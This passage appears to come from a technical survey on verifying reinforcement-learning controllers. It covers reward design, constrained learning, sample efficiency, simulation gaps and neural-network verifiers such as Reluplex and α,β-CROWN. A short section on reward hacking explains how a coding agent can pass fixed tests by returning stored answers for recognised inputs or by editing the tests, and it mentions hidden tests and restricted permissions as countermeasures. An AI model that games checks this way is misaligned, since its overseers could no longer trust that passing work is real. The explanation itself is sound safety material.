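Tracey and colleagues warn that a strongly negative α removes the incentive to improve any score except the worst. The formula can even penalize improving the others. If the score for controlling the current rises from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 while the outline score stays at 0.3, the combined reward falls from 0.328 to 0.321, so an engineer who saw only the reward would conclude that the controller had become slightly worse.

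### Finding settings that work

Tracey and colleagues tested how much these settings matter. In a task where the policy only had to hold the plasma steady, they tightened "good" to 0 and "bad" to 2.5 centimetres. The average error in the outline fell from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres.

They then tried the same X-point settings on the harder task of creating two X-points and bringing them together. This time, policies trained with the stricter reward from the start did worse than the original ones. Their average X-point error was 1.20 centimetres, up from 0.67, and they often failed to bring the second X-point into place. The researchers think the stricter reward gave too little guidance when an attempt was far off.

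Training with the forgiving reward first and then the strict one cut the error to 0.29 centimetres, compared with 0.54 centimetres after the same amount of extra training on the old reward. So the reward that best describes what engineers want may be a poor one to learn from. On the real tokamak, a controller trained with a reward shaped for X-point accuracy tracked the X-points better than an earlier controller, but then lost control of the plasma.

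Tracey and colleagues call reward design "an art". In slides for the talk *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tracey (2023) reports that the team had to revise the reward repeatedly before the plasma was stable. According to the slides, engineers who tune a traditional controller can usually see how each setting affects performance, whereas engineers who design a reward adjust the input to what Tracey calls a "black-box agent".

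An experiment with a simulated electric car shows how unclear that relationship can be. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to drive one kilometre using TD3, the two-critic algorithm that Fujimoto and colleagues developed. They changed only the weight on energy use:

| Weight on energy | Energy used (kWh) | Time (seconds) |
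|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 77.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.202 | 77.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.187 | 85.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 75.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.172 | 87.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.165 | 115.3 |

A higher weight generally saves energy and makes the trip slower. But when the weight rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the car used more energy and arrived almost ten seconds sooner. Chance differences between training runs may explain this. If so, a designer who needs the car to arrive within 80 seconds could not calculate the right weight in advance and would have to train a policy for each candidate weight and measure the result.

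Degrave and colleagues argue that a good reward specifies as little as possible, so that the algorithm can find its own solution. When they rewarded only a certain plasma position and current, the policy made the plasma rounder, which removed an instability that the controller would otherwise have had to counteract. That freedom helped here, but it had earlier led a policy to use coils in a way that put forces on the machine.

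*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward on another tokamak. The reward is 1 when the plasma matches the target shape and falls toward 0 as the two diverge. The paper's later controllers usually kept the average deviation below about 1.2 centimetres, so a simple reward can be enough, at least when the main requirement is to match a target.

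But a simple reward can leave out distinctions that matter. A reward based only on distance from the target treats a shift toward the vessel wall the same as an equal shift away from it. In one of Subbotin and colleagues' earlier tests, with more heating than in the reference case, the centre of the plasma stayed on target while its outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. The extra heating contributed to this, so a different reward might not have prevented it, but an engineer would want to measure the gap to the wall separately.

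### What a weighted sum cannot express

Better tuning cannot solve every problem, because some requirements do not fit into a weighted sum at all. Suppose the warehouse robot must be as fast as possible while colliding in no more than 1% of runs, and that it has three routes:

| Route | Steps | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 8 | 1.1% |
| Side aisle | 10 | 0.9% |
| Outer wall | 12 | 0% |

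The side aisle is the right route because it is the fastest one that meets the limit. With +30 for the goal, −1 per step and a penalty P for a collision at the last step, the side aisle scores higher than the outer wall only if P is below about 192, and higher than the doorway only if P is above 970, so no value of P gives it the highest score. The doorway scores highest until P reaches about 334, and the outer wall scores highest after that. The designers could add a bonus for using the side aisle, but only if they already knew it was the right route.

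Other requirements depend on what happened earlier. Suppose people in the warehouse want the robot to be predictable, so it should always pass them on the same side. It meets one person in the first aisle and another in the second. Let a and b be the rewards for passing on the left and right in the first aisle, and c and d the corresponding rewards in the second. The designers want both consistent policies, which earn a + c and b + d, to score higher than both inconsistent ones, which earn a + d and b + c. This is impossible because each pair of scores adds up to a + b + c + d.

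This is difficult because the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state also recorded which side the robot chose in the first aisle, the designers could reward it for choosing the same side again. Temporal logic and reward machines are systematic ways to add this kind of memory.

### When a policy earns the reward without doing the job

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not want, such as the robot stepping back and forth to collect rewards for progress. Svedlund and colleagues point out that such behaviour can be unsafe and that designers may not immediately be able to tell it from the clumsiness of a policy that is still learning.

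Checking results more precisely helps with some tasks. Developers often call the 0-or-1 reward from the language-model experiments a verifiable reward, because a program can check the outcome. For agents that write software, developers can similarly run each program against a set of tests.

The word "verifiable" here describes the result of one attempt, not the policy that produced it. An agent can pass a fixed set of tests by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. If it is allowed to edit the tests, it can also make them easier. Hidden tests and restricted permissions make both tricks harder, but a pass still covers only the tested inputs.

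### Constraints and machine-written rewards

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps some requirements out of the weighted sum. The designers define a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and set a limit d on its average:

maximise E[return] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

A common method still uses a penalty, λ, but adjusts it automatically. After each batch of runs, the program compares the measured cost with the limit:

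λ ← max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d))

The step size η sets how quickly the penalty changes. The penalty rises when the robot collides more often than the limit allows and falls when it collides less often. Designers can then state a limit of 1% directly, instead of searching for a penalty that produces it. They also get a separate estimate of the collision rate to compare with the requirement.

In the example with three routes, the robot's collision rate is 1.1% while it uses the doorway. This is over the limit, so λ rises. When λ reaches about 334, the outer wall becomes the better choice, the collision rate drops to zero, and λ starts to fall. The best solution on average is to take the doorway in ten runs out of eleven and the outer wall in the other. The robot then takes 8.4 steps on average, which is faster than the side aisle, and collides in exactly 1% of runs. This meets the limit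 on average, although the collision rate on doorway runs is still 1.1%.

The mixture is acceptable if the requirement concerns the overall number of accidents, but if every trip must have a collision risk of at most 1%, the robot violates the requirement most of the time. In either case, the program estimates the cost from a limited number of runs, or with a second critic that can make the same kinds of errors as the first, so training with a constraint does not prove that the finished policy satisfies it.

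Svedlund and colleagues avoid the problem of weights by learning a model of the vehicle. They then compute a speed plan that minimises energy, with the arrival time and speed limits as hard constraints, and use a conventional controller to follow it. When they set the deadline to 75.2 seconds, the time taken by the TD3 policy with a weight of 0.5, their car used 0.181 kilowatt-hours, about 8% less than the policy's 0.197. They did not try to tune the TD3 reward carefully, so more tuning might close part of the gap. Their method also assumes that the route is known in advance, and the real vehicle meets the constraints only as far as it follows the plan.

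A language model can also write the reward function. The designer describes the task, the model writes candidate reward functions, and a program trains a policy with each one. The designer or an automatic test then scores the policies, and the model uses the results to write new candidates. This could save the designer much trial and error, particularly in choosing terms that help learning.

For verification, however, much depends on the test used to choose the reward. A reward that encourages risky shortcuts can score highest if the test measures only how often the robot reaches its goal. If the test measures every requirement well, engineers can use it to evaluate any policy, and it hardly matters who wrote the reward. An engineer might also have to read reward code with unfamiliar terms that no person chose.

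### What a high score shows

Degrave and colleagues scale their reward so that a second of perfect control scores 100 points. The policy acts 10,000 times per second, so each step scores at most 0.01. A controller could score 99 by being very slightly off throughout, or by being perfect except for 100 consecutive steps that score zero, as long as they do not trigger an early ending. Those 100 steps last ten milliseconds, and Subbotin and colleagues note that instabilities in a tokamak can grow within milliseconds.

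A score can sometimes put a limit on how often a policy fails. Suppose the warehouse robot's collision penalty is 1,970 and its fastest possible route takes 8 steps. A run without a collision then earns at most 22, and a run with a collision earns less than −1,970. If the true average return is 18, the collision rate p has to satisfy

18 ≤ 22 − p × (22 + 1,970)

so p is at most about 0.2%. That would be enough for a requirement of 1%, but not for one of 0.01%. The calculation also requires the exact average, which engineers can only estimate.

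The limit becomes looser as designers add terms. If the reward also included up to 20 points per run for smooth driving, the highest possible return would be 42, and an average of 18 would be compatible with a collision rate of 1.2%. A modest penalty loosens the limit further. With a reward like the walking robot's, where many small gains can outweigh an occasional violation, a high total doesn't show that the robot met any particular requirement.

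Two policies trained on the same reward can also behave differently in new conditions. In *CARO*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained several controllers for a four-legged robot with the same reward function, on flat ground and with at most 3 kilograms of added weight. The controllers differed in how well they handled heavier loads and rougher terrain, which the researchers had to test separately.

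For this reason, robotics researchers often judge finished policies by measures other than reward. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) sorts simulated trials into three groups. A trial was a success if the robot walked off the edge of the test terrain in time, a failure if part of its body touched something it should not have, and "stuck" otherwise. An engineer can compare the share of successes with a requirement such as "cross the terrain with a probability of at least 0.95" without knowing the reward weights used in training.

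## How the need for training data makes verification harder

A robot trained with model-free methods usually needs far more than an hour of driving to learn from each reward function, which makes trying out reward functions a burden. The need for so much experience also affects where training takes place and how often engineers can repeat it, and therefore how much anyone can show about the finished policy.

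### Why model-free methods need so many samples

A sample records one step, and most of it describes how the machine moves. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot whose sensors report 64 numbers at each step, covering the positions and speeds of 29 joints and the robot's rotation and tilt. A program that learns a model can compare its predictions with all of those numbers. A model-free program also reads them, but it judges an action only by the reward, a single number, and by value estimates built from earlier rewards.

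The reward also rarely shows which action caused it. Suppose the warehouse robot clips a shelf at step 100 because it entered the aisle at a bad angle at step 80. With Monte Carlo estimation, the collision lowers the return of every earlier action, good or bad, and separating them requires averaging over many runs. With the simplest temporal-difference learning, the collision's effect on the value estimates moves back about one step per run.

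What the program learns is also hard to reuse. *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (Plaat, Kosters and Preuss, 2020) says that a model-free learner uses a sample once and throws it away, while a model-based learner builds it into a model that it can use many times. This description of model-free learners fits PPO better than TD3 or soft actor-critic, which store old samples and train on them repeatedly. But even those algorithms turn the samples into values, which depend on the reward and the policy. If the designers change the reward, the wheels still slip on dust in the same way, but the program has to learn its values again.

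### What the theory shows

Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared the two approaches on a standard problem from control theory. The system follows

x_(t+1) = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t

Here x is a state of n numbers, u is an action of d numbers, and w is random noise. The cost grows with the square of the distance from a target state. The matrices A and B are unknown. The model-based method estimates them from N runs of T steps each, then computes a controller as if the estimates were exact. The model-free method, REINFORCE, adjusts the controller directly based on the observed costs. It often subtracts a baseline, such as the value function, from the return to reduce the variance of its gradient estimates.

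The table shows how far each method's average cost exceeds the best possible cost when N is large, leaving out constants. The last column compares the number of runs needed for equal performance when n = 12, d = 4 and T = 100.

| Method | Excess cost | Runs needed, relative to model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | at most nd/N | 1 |
| REINFORCE, minimal baseline | at least T²dn³/N | 1,440,000 |
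| REINFORCE, exact value function as baseline | at least Tdn²/N | 1,200 |
| REINFORCE, exact advantage (Q − V) | at least d²n/N | 4 |

These ratios show how the need for data grows, but they don't predict how much data a particular robot would need, because the constants could change them considerably. The last two rows also understate how much data REINFORCE needs, because computing an exact value function or advantage requires knowing A and B.

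The result covers only linear systems with Gaussian noise and an objective that does not penalize actions. In these cases, the best controller cancels out the state at every step. Tu and Recht chose them because policy-gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the best controller in general. They also studied estimating the value function of a fixed controller. In the long run, a temporal-difference method always had a larger error than a method that first estimated the dynamics, and on some systems the gap grew in proportion to n.

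*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proved that model-free algorithms can need exponentially more runs than model-based ones. In one family of problems, each lasting H steps, a model-based algorithm can find a solution with a number of runs polynomial in H. A model-free algorithm needs on the order of 2^H runs, which is about a billion for H = 30. With far fewer runs, on at least one problem in the family, it has at least a one-in-three chance of returning a policy that falls short of the optimum by more than half the maximum reward.

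Here, a "model-free" algorithm gets information about a state only through the scores that its candidate value functions or policies give it. Richer candidate functions can remove the gap by revealing more about the state. The model-based algorithm also starts with a set of candidate models that includes the true one, which is a strong assumption for a warehouse. Sun and colleagues note that there is almost no gap in problems small enough to store in a table.

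In *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023) proved a similar exponential limit that also covers some model-based methods, including planning by tree search. The limit does not apply to methods that learn a smooth model and use calculus to work out how each action affects the result.

According to the blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, nobody knows whether a model-free learner whose candidate value functions include the correct one can always learn efficiently from ordinary runs, even when the environment is reasonably easy to explore. It can if it is able to restart from states it has already visited, which is possible in a simulator but not in a warehouse full of people.

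### How much experience robots use

Reinforcement learning already needed a lot of training data when Irpan (2018) collected figures in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. The best version of DQN at the time needed 18 million frames, about 83 hours of play, to match human performance on the median Atari game. Simple simulated robots needed between 100,000 and 10 million training steps.

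Recent robot policies often use more training data, because fast simulators have made harder tasks practical. *MorFiC* (2026) trains each policy for a four-legged robot on 400 million steps. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (2025) uses 5 billion steps to train one policy for 50 robots, or 100 million per robot. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) trains a "teacher" policy on about 3.9 billion steps, with 8,192 simulated robots each taking 24 steps in each of 20,000 rounds. The "student" policy takes another 2 billion steps.

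At 50 actions per second, a common rate for walking robots, 400 million steps would take one robot about three months without a break, and 3.9 billion would take about two and a half years.

### Evidence about a simulator

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) argues against training on a real robot for that long because the robot wears out, may fall badly, and needs people to watch it and set it upright again. Nearly all current research on walking robots therefore starts in simulation. The training logs, value function and measured success rate describe a simulated robot. To apply them to a real one, engineers need a separate argument about the simulation gap, the difference between the simulator and the real machine.

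The usual precaution is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings during training. *MorFiC* varies the friction of the ground between 0.5 and 1.25, pushes the robot every 15 seconds and delays its commands. If a policy works across the whole friction range, engineers only need to know that the real floor's friction lies within it. But randomization covers only what the simulator represents, and varying the friction does not reproduce a loose cable wrapping around a leg.

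Small omissions from the learner's state can also matter. Svedlund and colleagues report that model-free methods are more sensitive than expected to fast effects that the state leaves out, such as the electrical delay in a motor. Engineers may have to accept much less responsive control to keep the system stable.

Developers can also test a policy in a simulator it was not trained in. *Booster Gym* (2025) trains humanoid policies in one simulator and tests them in two others. Such testing can expose a policy that relies on a quirk of the training simulator, but not an error that all three simulators share, such as an incorrect weight for the robot.

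Even within the simulator, a billion training steps do not test the final policy a billion times, because earlier policies took almost all of those steps, often with random noise added to their actions to help them explore. Engineers usually switch this noise off after training. Bohlinger and Peters (2026) found in *XMimic and XSoma* that training with noise can hide a serious fault in the noise-free policy. When all of their simulated humanoids trained with noise, the noise-free policy eventually sank into a crouch and fell in up to 61% of its test runs. Letting half of the robots act without noise during training solved the problem. Their method learns a model, but a model-free policy trained only with noise also needs to be tested without it.

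### Retraining and checking again

Suppose tests show that a warehouse robot sometimes takes a corner too tightly. A trained policy has no line of code to correct, so the engineer changes the simulator or the reward and trains again. The new policy may fail tests that the old one passed.

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes the normal way to develop a robot. Engineers train a policy in simulation, test it on the robot, correct whatever the simulator got wrong and retrain, until the policy is reliable. The amount of computation needed for each round varies enormously. According to Liao and colleagues, SONIC, a model-free system that teaches a humanoid to copy human movements, took a week to train on 128 graphics processors (GPUs). A team that finds a fault after such a run may prefer to work around it rather than retrain.

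Repeated rounds also weaken statistical evidence. In the earlier example, a policy with a 1% failure rate had less than a 5% chance of getting through 300 test runs without a failure. Now suppose the engineers train ten policies in turn, each with a 1% failure rate, and give each one a fresh set of 300 runs. The chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If the engineers deploy the first policy that passes and report only its result, they cannot claim 95% confidence. They need to either make the test stricter to account for the failed attempts or reserve a final test that they use only once.

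Changing the reward starts the same cycle, even when the change concerns a different requirement. Bohlinger and Peters trained a humanoid with PPO and increased the penalties for unwanted movements as the robot improved. The robot followed its speed commands best after about 11 minutes, then less well as the penalties rose. An engineer who had checked its speed before the penalties rose would have had to check it again.

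Searching for a good reward multiplies the computation needed for training. *RDA* (2026) uses an AI model to design rewards over five rounds, training a policy for each of four or eight candidates per round. A full search takes 20 to 40 GPU-hours per task in one set of benchmarks and 240 to 360 in another. Seo and colleagues use fewer than ten reward terms, where earlier designs often had more than twenty, so they can try out settings faster.

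### The reply that simulated data is cheap

Irpan accepted in 2018 that a method's need for experience doesn't matter in games, where experience is easy to generate, but he thought that most real-world settings were different. For walking robots, the argument that experience is easy to generate is much stronger now. *MorFiC*'s 400 million steps take about two hours on a laptop, and Seo and colleagues use a model-free method to train a humanoid to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes on one consumer GPU. *∇PO* (2026) uses the simulator's equations to calculate how each action affects the reward. On a task of copying human movements, it takes 1.5 minutes to match the performance that PPO first reached after five hours.

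At these speeds, retraining after a failed check and testing in simulation both take little time. Bohlinger and Peters tested each saved walking policy in 2,048 runs of 20 seconds, which is more than 11 hours of simulated walking per policy.

Some simulations are still slow. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, runs 2.03 million steps per second for balancing a pole on a cart, but only 8,860 for pushing a soft object. At those rates, 400 million steps would take a little over three minutes for the pole and twelve and a half hours for the soft object, not counting time spent on learning.

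Generating more simulated data also does not make the simulator more accurate. Running it a thousand times longer gives a more precise estimate of how often the robot fails in simulation, but if the simulated friction is wrong, that estimate describes a different floor from the one the robot will use. Faster simulation does not speed up tests on real machines, so a team that can train a new policy every few minutes will produce far more policies than it can test on hardware.

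### Learning a model instead

Model-based reinforcement learning could help by reducing the need for data and by supplying the description of the environment that a verifier needs.

Liao and colleagues' method repeats three stages. First, the current policy collects data in a simulator. Next, the program trains a second neural network, called a world model, to predict the next state from the current state and action. Finally, it runs the policy inside the world model for 32 steps, about 0.64 seconds, and uses calculus to find how to change the policy's weights to raise the reward.

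This saved a lot of computing time. On a set of 40 recorded movements, the policy reached 82% of the maximum reward in 1.2 hours on one GPU. With the same movements and reward, PPO reached 60% after 18 hours on one GPU and 72% on eight. Bohlinger and Peters also found that their world-model method needed less data, learning to walk with an eighth of the simulator steps that Seo and colleagues' model-free algorithm needed.

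The saving can be larger when engineers already know the form of the equations. For instance, Svedlund and colleagues knew that air resistance grows with the square of a vehicle's speed, so they had to estimate only a few parameters. Their method used at least 100 times fewer steps than two model-free algorithms. The advantage may shrink without such knowledge because, Plaat and colleagues warn, a network large enough to model a complicated system may itself need a lot of data.

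A model helps verification because engineers can test its predictions on the real machine, for instance by loading a robot and measuring its stopping distance. Svedlund and colleagues point out that engineers can check whether the model is reasonable, then design a controller and examine its stability margins before running it on the real machine. In principle, a verifier can also combine the model with the policy and check a closed-loop property.

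A world model made for training may not be suitable for verification. Liao and colleagues' model learns only from simulator data, so it approximates a simulator that approximates the robot. They also left sudden pushes out of training because their model could not represent them, so a proof based on that model would not cover pushes either. During training, the model needs to be accurate for only 32 steps at a time, but a requirement such as "never fall" covers the whole run.

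### How model errors enter a guarantee

Suppose the model's prediction of the next state is wrong by at most ε, and a single step can multiply the distance between two nearby states by at most L. If the real robot and the model start in the same state and follow the same policy, the distance between them after t steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1))

With an error of one millimetre per step, the limit after 100 steps is just under 1 centimetre for L = 0.9, 10 centimetres for L = 1 and about 2.6 metres for L = 1.05. To guarantee that the real robot never touches a shelf, the verifier has to prove that the modelled robot always stays at least that far from it. A 10-centimetre margin may be practical in a warehouse aisle, but 2.6 metres is not.

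Requirements about probabilities have a similar limit. If the model's probability for any outcome of a single step is wrong by at most ε, its collision probability over T steps is wrong by at most Tε. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the error is at most one percentage point. A proof that the modelled robot collides in at most 0.5% of runs then guarantees only that the real robot collides in at most 1.5%, which is not enough if the requirement is 1%.

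In both calculations, ε has to be the largest error anywhere the robot might go. Engineers usually measure the average error over the states in their data, which can be small even if the model is badly wrong somewhere the robot rarely went. Training can make this worse by favouring actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. To draw any conclusion about unvisited states, engineers need an assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to the next. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that a system stays safe while a program is still learning its dynamics, but the proof relies on assumptions of this kind.

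More data does not remove every error. *Learning Dynamics under Environmental Constraints via Measurement-Induced Bundle Structures* (2025) proves a two-part upper bound on the model's error for its own method. One part shrinks toward zero as learning continues, but the other stays proportional to the sensors' measurement error, δ. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is 1 − e^(−c/δ²) for some constant c, so halving the measurement error would raise a guarantee of 86% to about 99.96%.

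Engineers can narrow the simulation gap by fitting a model to data from the real machine, which is more practical when the method needs less data. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts a two-legged robot's policy using dynamics learned from real-world data, and tests the robot on oiled ground and with a load equal to 80% of its weight. Collecting such data is risky because the most informative data comes from conditions that the model does not yet predict well. The paper leaves safe data collection to future work.

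## The case for verifying the trained network as it stands

A policy network is hard for people to read, but it is an exact mathematical function, so a computer can work out its output for any input. Some researchers therefore propose to leave the trained policy unchanged and analyze it with a program that can reason about all of its weights together. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) consider manual reasoning about large networks impossible and give this as a reason to build automatic tools.

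Direct verification also avoids some of the difficulties that training creates. The verifier needs only the finished network and the requirement, so the number of terms in the reward and the length of training don't matter. If the engineers retrain the policy, they can rerun the same checks without rewriting them.

### The single-step problem

A single-step check needs a set of inputs X, a network f and a set of forbidden outputs Y. The verifier then has to answer one question:

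Is there any x in X for which f(x) is in Y?

For the warehouse robot facing an obstacle, X contains every laser reading within a fixed margin of the expected one, and Y contains every output that ranks "forward" first. The verifier either finds a counterexample, which is a reading in X that produces an output in Y, or proves that none exists.

The difficulty comes from the network's hidden units. In most of the networks that researchers verify, each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that everything in the network except functions like this is linear. If each unit were fixed as on (z positive) or off, the question would become a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly.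 But n units can be on or off in up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex, a solver designed by Katz and colleagues, avoids most of these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex gives each unit one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first allows the pair to break the ReLU rule. It then repeatedly picks a variable that is out of bounds, or a pair that breaks the rule, and repairs it. It only occasionally has to guess whether a unit is on or off and try the other case later. In the researchers' experiments, the solver could ignore many of the units, which made the search at least ten times smaller.

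Earlier purpose-built verifiers had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from the early prototype of ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network takes five numbers about the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Reluplex proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course.

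The ACAS Xu networks still appear in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual contest between verifiers. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 contest included 186 ACAS Xu checks and allowed 116 seconds for each.

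### Bound propagation

Most of today's leading verifiers start by computing outer bounds on what the network can output, rather than looking for an exact answer. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, the property holds.

A very small network shows how this works. Suppose it takes a requested speed x, between 0 and 1 metre per second, and outputs

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2)

For requests up to 0.2, the second term is zero and y equals x. For faster requests, y = x − (x − 0.2) = 0.2. The network is a speed limiter, and its true output range is [0, 0.2]. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.3.

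The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out a range for each unit and combines the ranges:

ReLU(x) is in [0, 1]

ReLU(x − 0.2) is in [0, 0.8]

y is in [0 − 0.8, 1 − 0] = [−0.8, 1]

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement. An output of 1 would need x to be 1 in the first term and at most 0.2 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not record that both terms depend on the same x.

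Linear bounds keep that information. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, uses them. If a unit's input z can be anywhere from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. For the second unit of the speed limiter, ℓ is −0.2 and u is 0.8, so the upper line works out to 0.8x. The first unit is never negative and simply equals x. Therefore

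x − 0.8x ≤ y ≤ x − α(x − 0.2)

The left side is never below 0. The right side depends on the slope α. With α = 0, it is x, which can be as high as 1, but with α = 1, it is exactly 0.2. A good slope therefore gives the true range at once. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, hence the α in its name.

In a large network, the verifier carries these lines backward from the output to the input, one layer at a time. This produces a single linear bound on the whole network, and simple arithmetic is enough to find the bound's lowest value over a box of inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues compare the computation needed for one such pass to that needed for a gradient in training.

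### Branch-and-bound

In most large networks, no choice of slopes makes the bounds exact. The verifier can divide the input set into smaller pieces and bound each one separately, a procedure called branch-and-bound. On smaller pieces, more units are always on or always off, and the verifier can treat those exactly.

If the verifier splits the speed limiter's inputs at 0.2, the second unit is always off in the lower piece, so y = x. In the upper piece both units are always on, so y = 0.2. Together the pieces give the true range of [0, 0.2], whatever the slope. The same split is not enough with interval arithmetic, which still gives [−0.6, 1] for the upper piece.

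A verifier does not know in advance that 0.2 is the best place to split, so it might just cut each piece in half. Even with the poor slope α = 0, this proves the requirement in two cuts:

| Range of x | Upper bound on y | At most 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | No, so split |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | No, so split |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

When there are several inputs, the verifier also has to choose which one to split. It can choose the one with the widest range or the one that the linear bound depends on most. α,β-CROWN processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Before attempting a proof, it briefly searches for a counterexample, since a single one disproves the property. If it runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

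### Hardness in the worst case

Splitting can take a very long time. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns any 3-SAT problem, a well-known type of logic puzzle, into a ReLU network, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

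Despite that result, some trained policies may be easy to verify. A network that controls a robot is not built to encode a logic puzzle, and Katz and colleagues note that solvers of this kind often perform reasonably well in practice. But engineers cannot tell from a network's size alone whether a check will take a second or a month.

Finding out how much of the input set is unsafe is harder still. A counterexample shows that a policy fails on at least one input, but not whether it fails on only one or on half of them. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that counting the bad inputs is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in the counting class #P. They define the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in X that lead to a forbidden output.

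Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether any input in the set breaks the property and whether any input satisfies it. If the set contains both kinds, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half, until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In a small example with two input variables, each rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs were unsafe, a violation rate of 87.7%.

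An engineer could use violation rates to choose between two policies that both fail a check. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this measure to learned policies. However, the violation rate weights every input equally. A policy could have a low rate and still fail often if its actions keep taking the robot into the small unsafe region.

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares several ways to map the unsafe region. The exact method describes the whole region. PREMAP finds part of it using linear bounds and splitting. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also rely on sampling, so their guarantees hold only with a certain probability. The tasks in the comparison are avoiding aircraft collisions (VCAS), balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and steering an aircraft back into formation.

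| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352.21 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.37 |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.42 |
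| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656.47 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260.23 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 |

On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times faster than the exact method but missed 9% of the unsafe region. On the other tasks, the fast methods missed between 10% and 25%. Such a map can show engineers where to collect more training data, but it would be risky to use it as a complete list of situations to avoid.

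### What verifiers could do in 2026

The VNN-COMP competition gives a good picture of how far single-step verification has come. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and the main track had 16 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets. Its main track contained 3,373 checks, and a second track for less widely supported problems contained another 245. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

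A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organizers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each set of problems received 100. The table shows the top five tools in the main track and two others with many errors.

| Tool | Score | Checks solved | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
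| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

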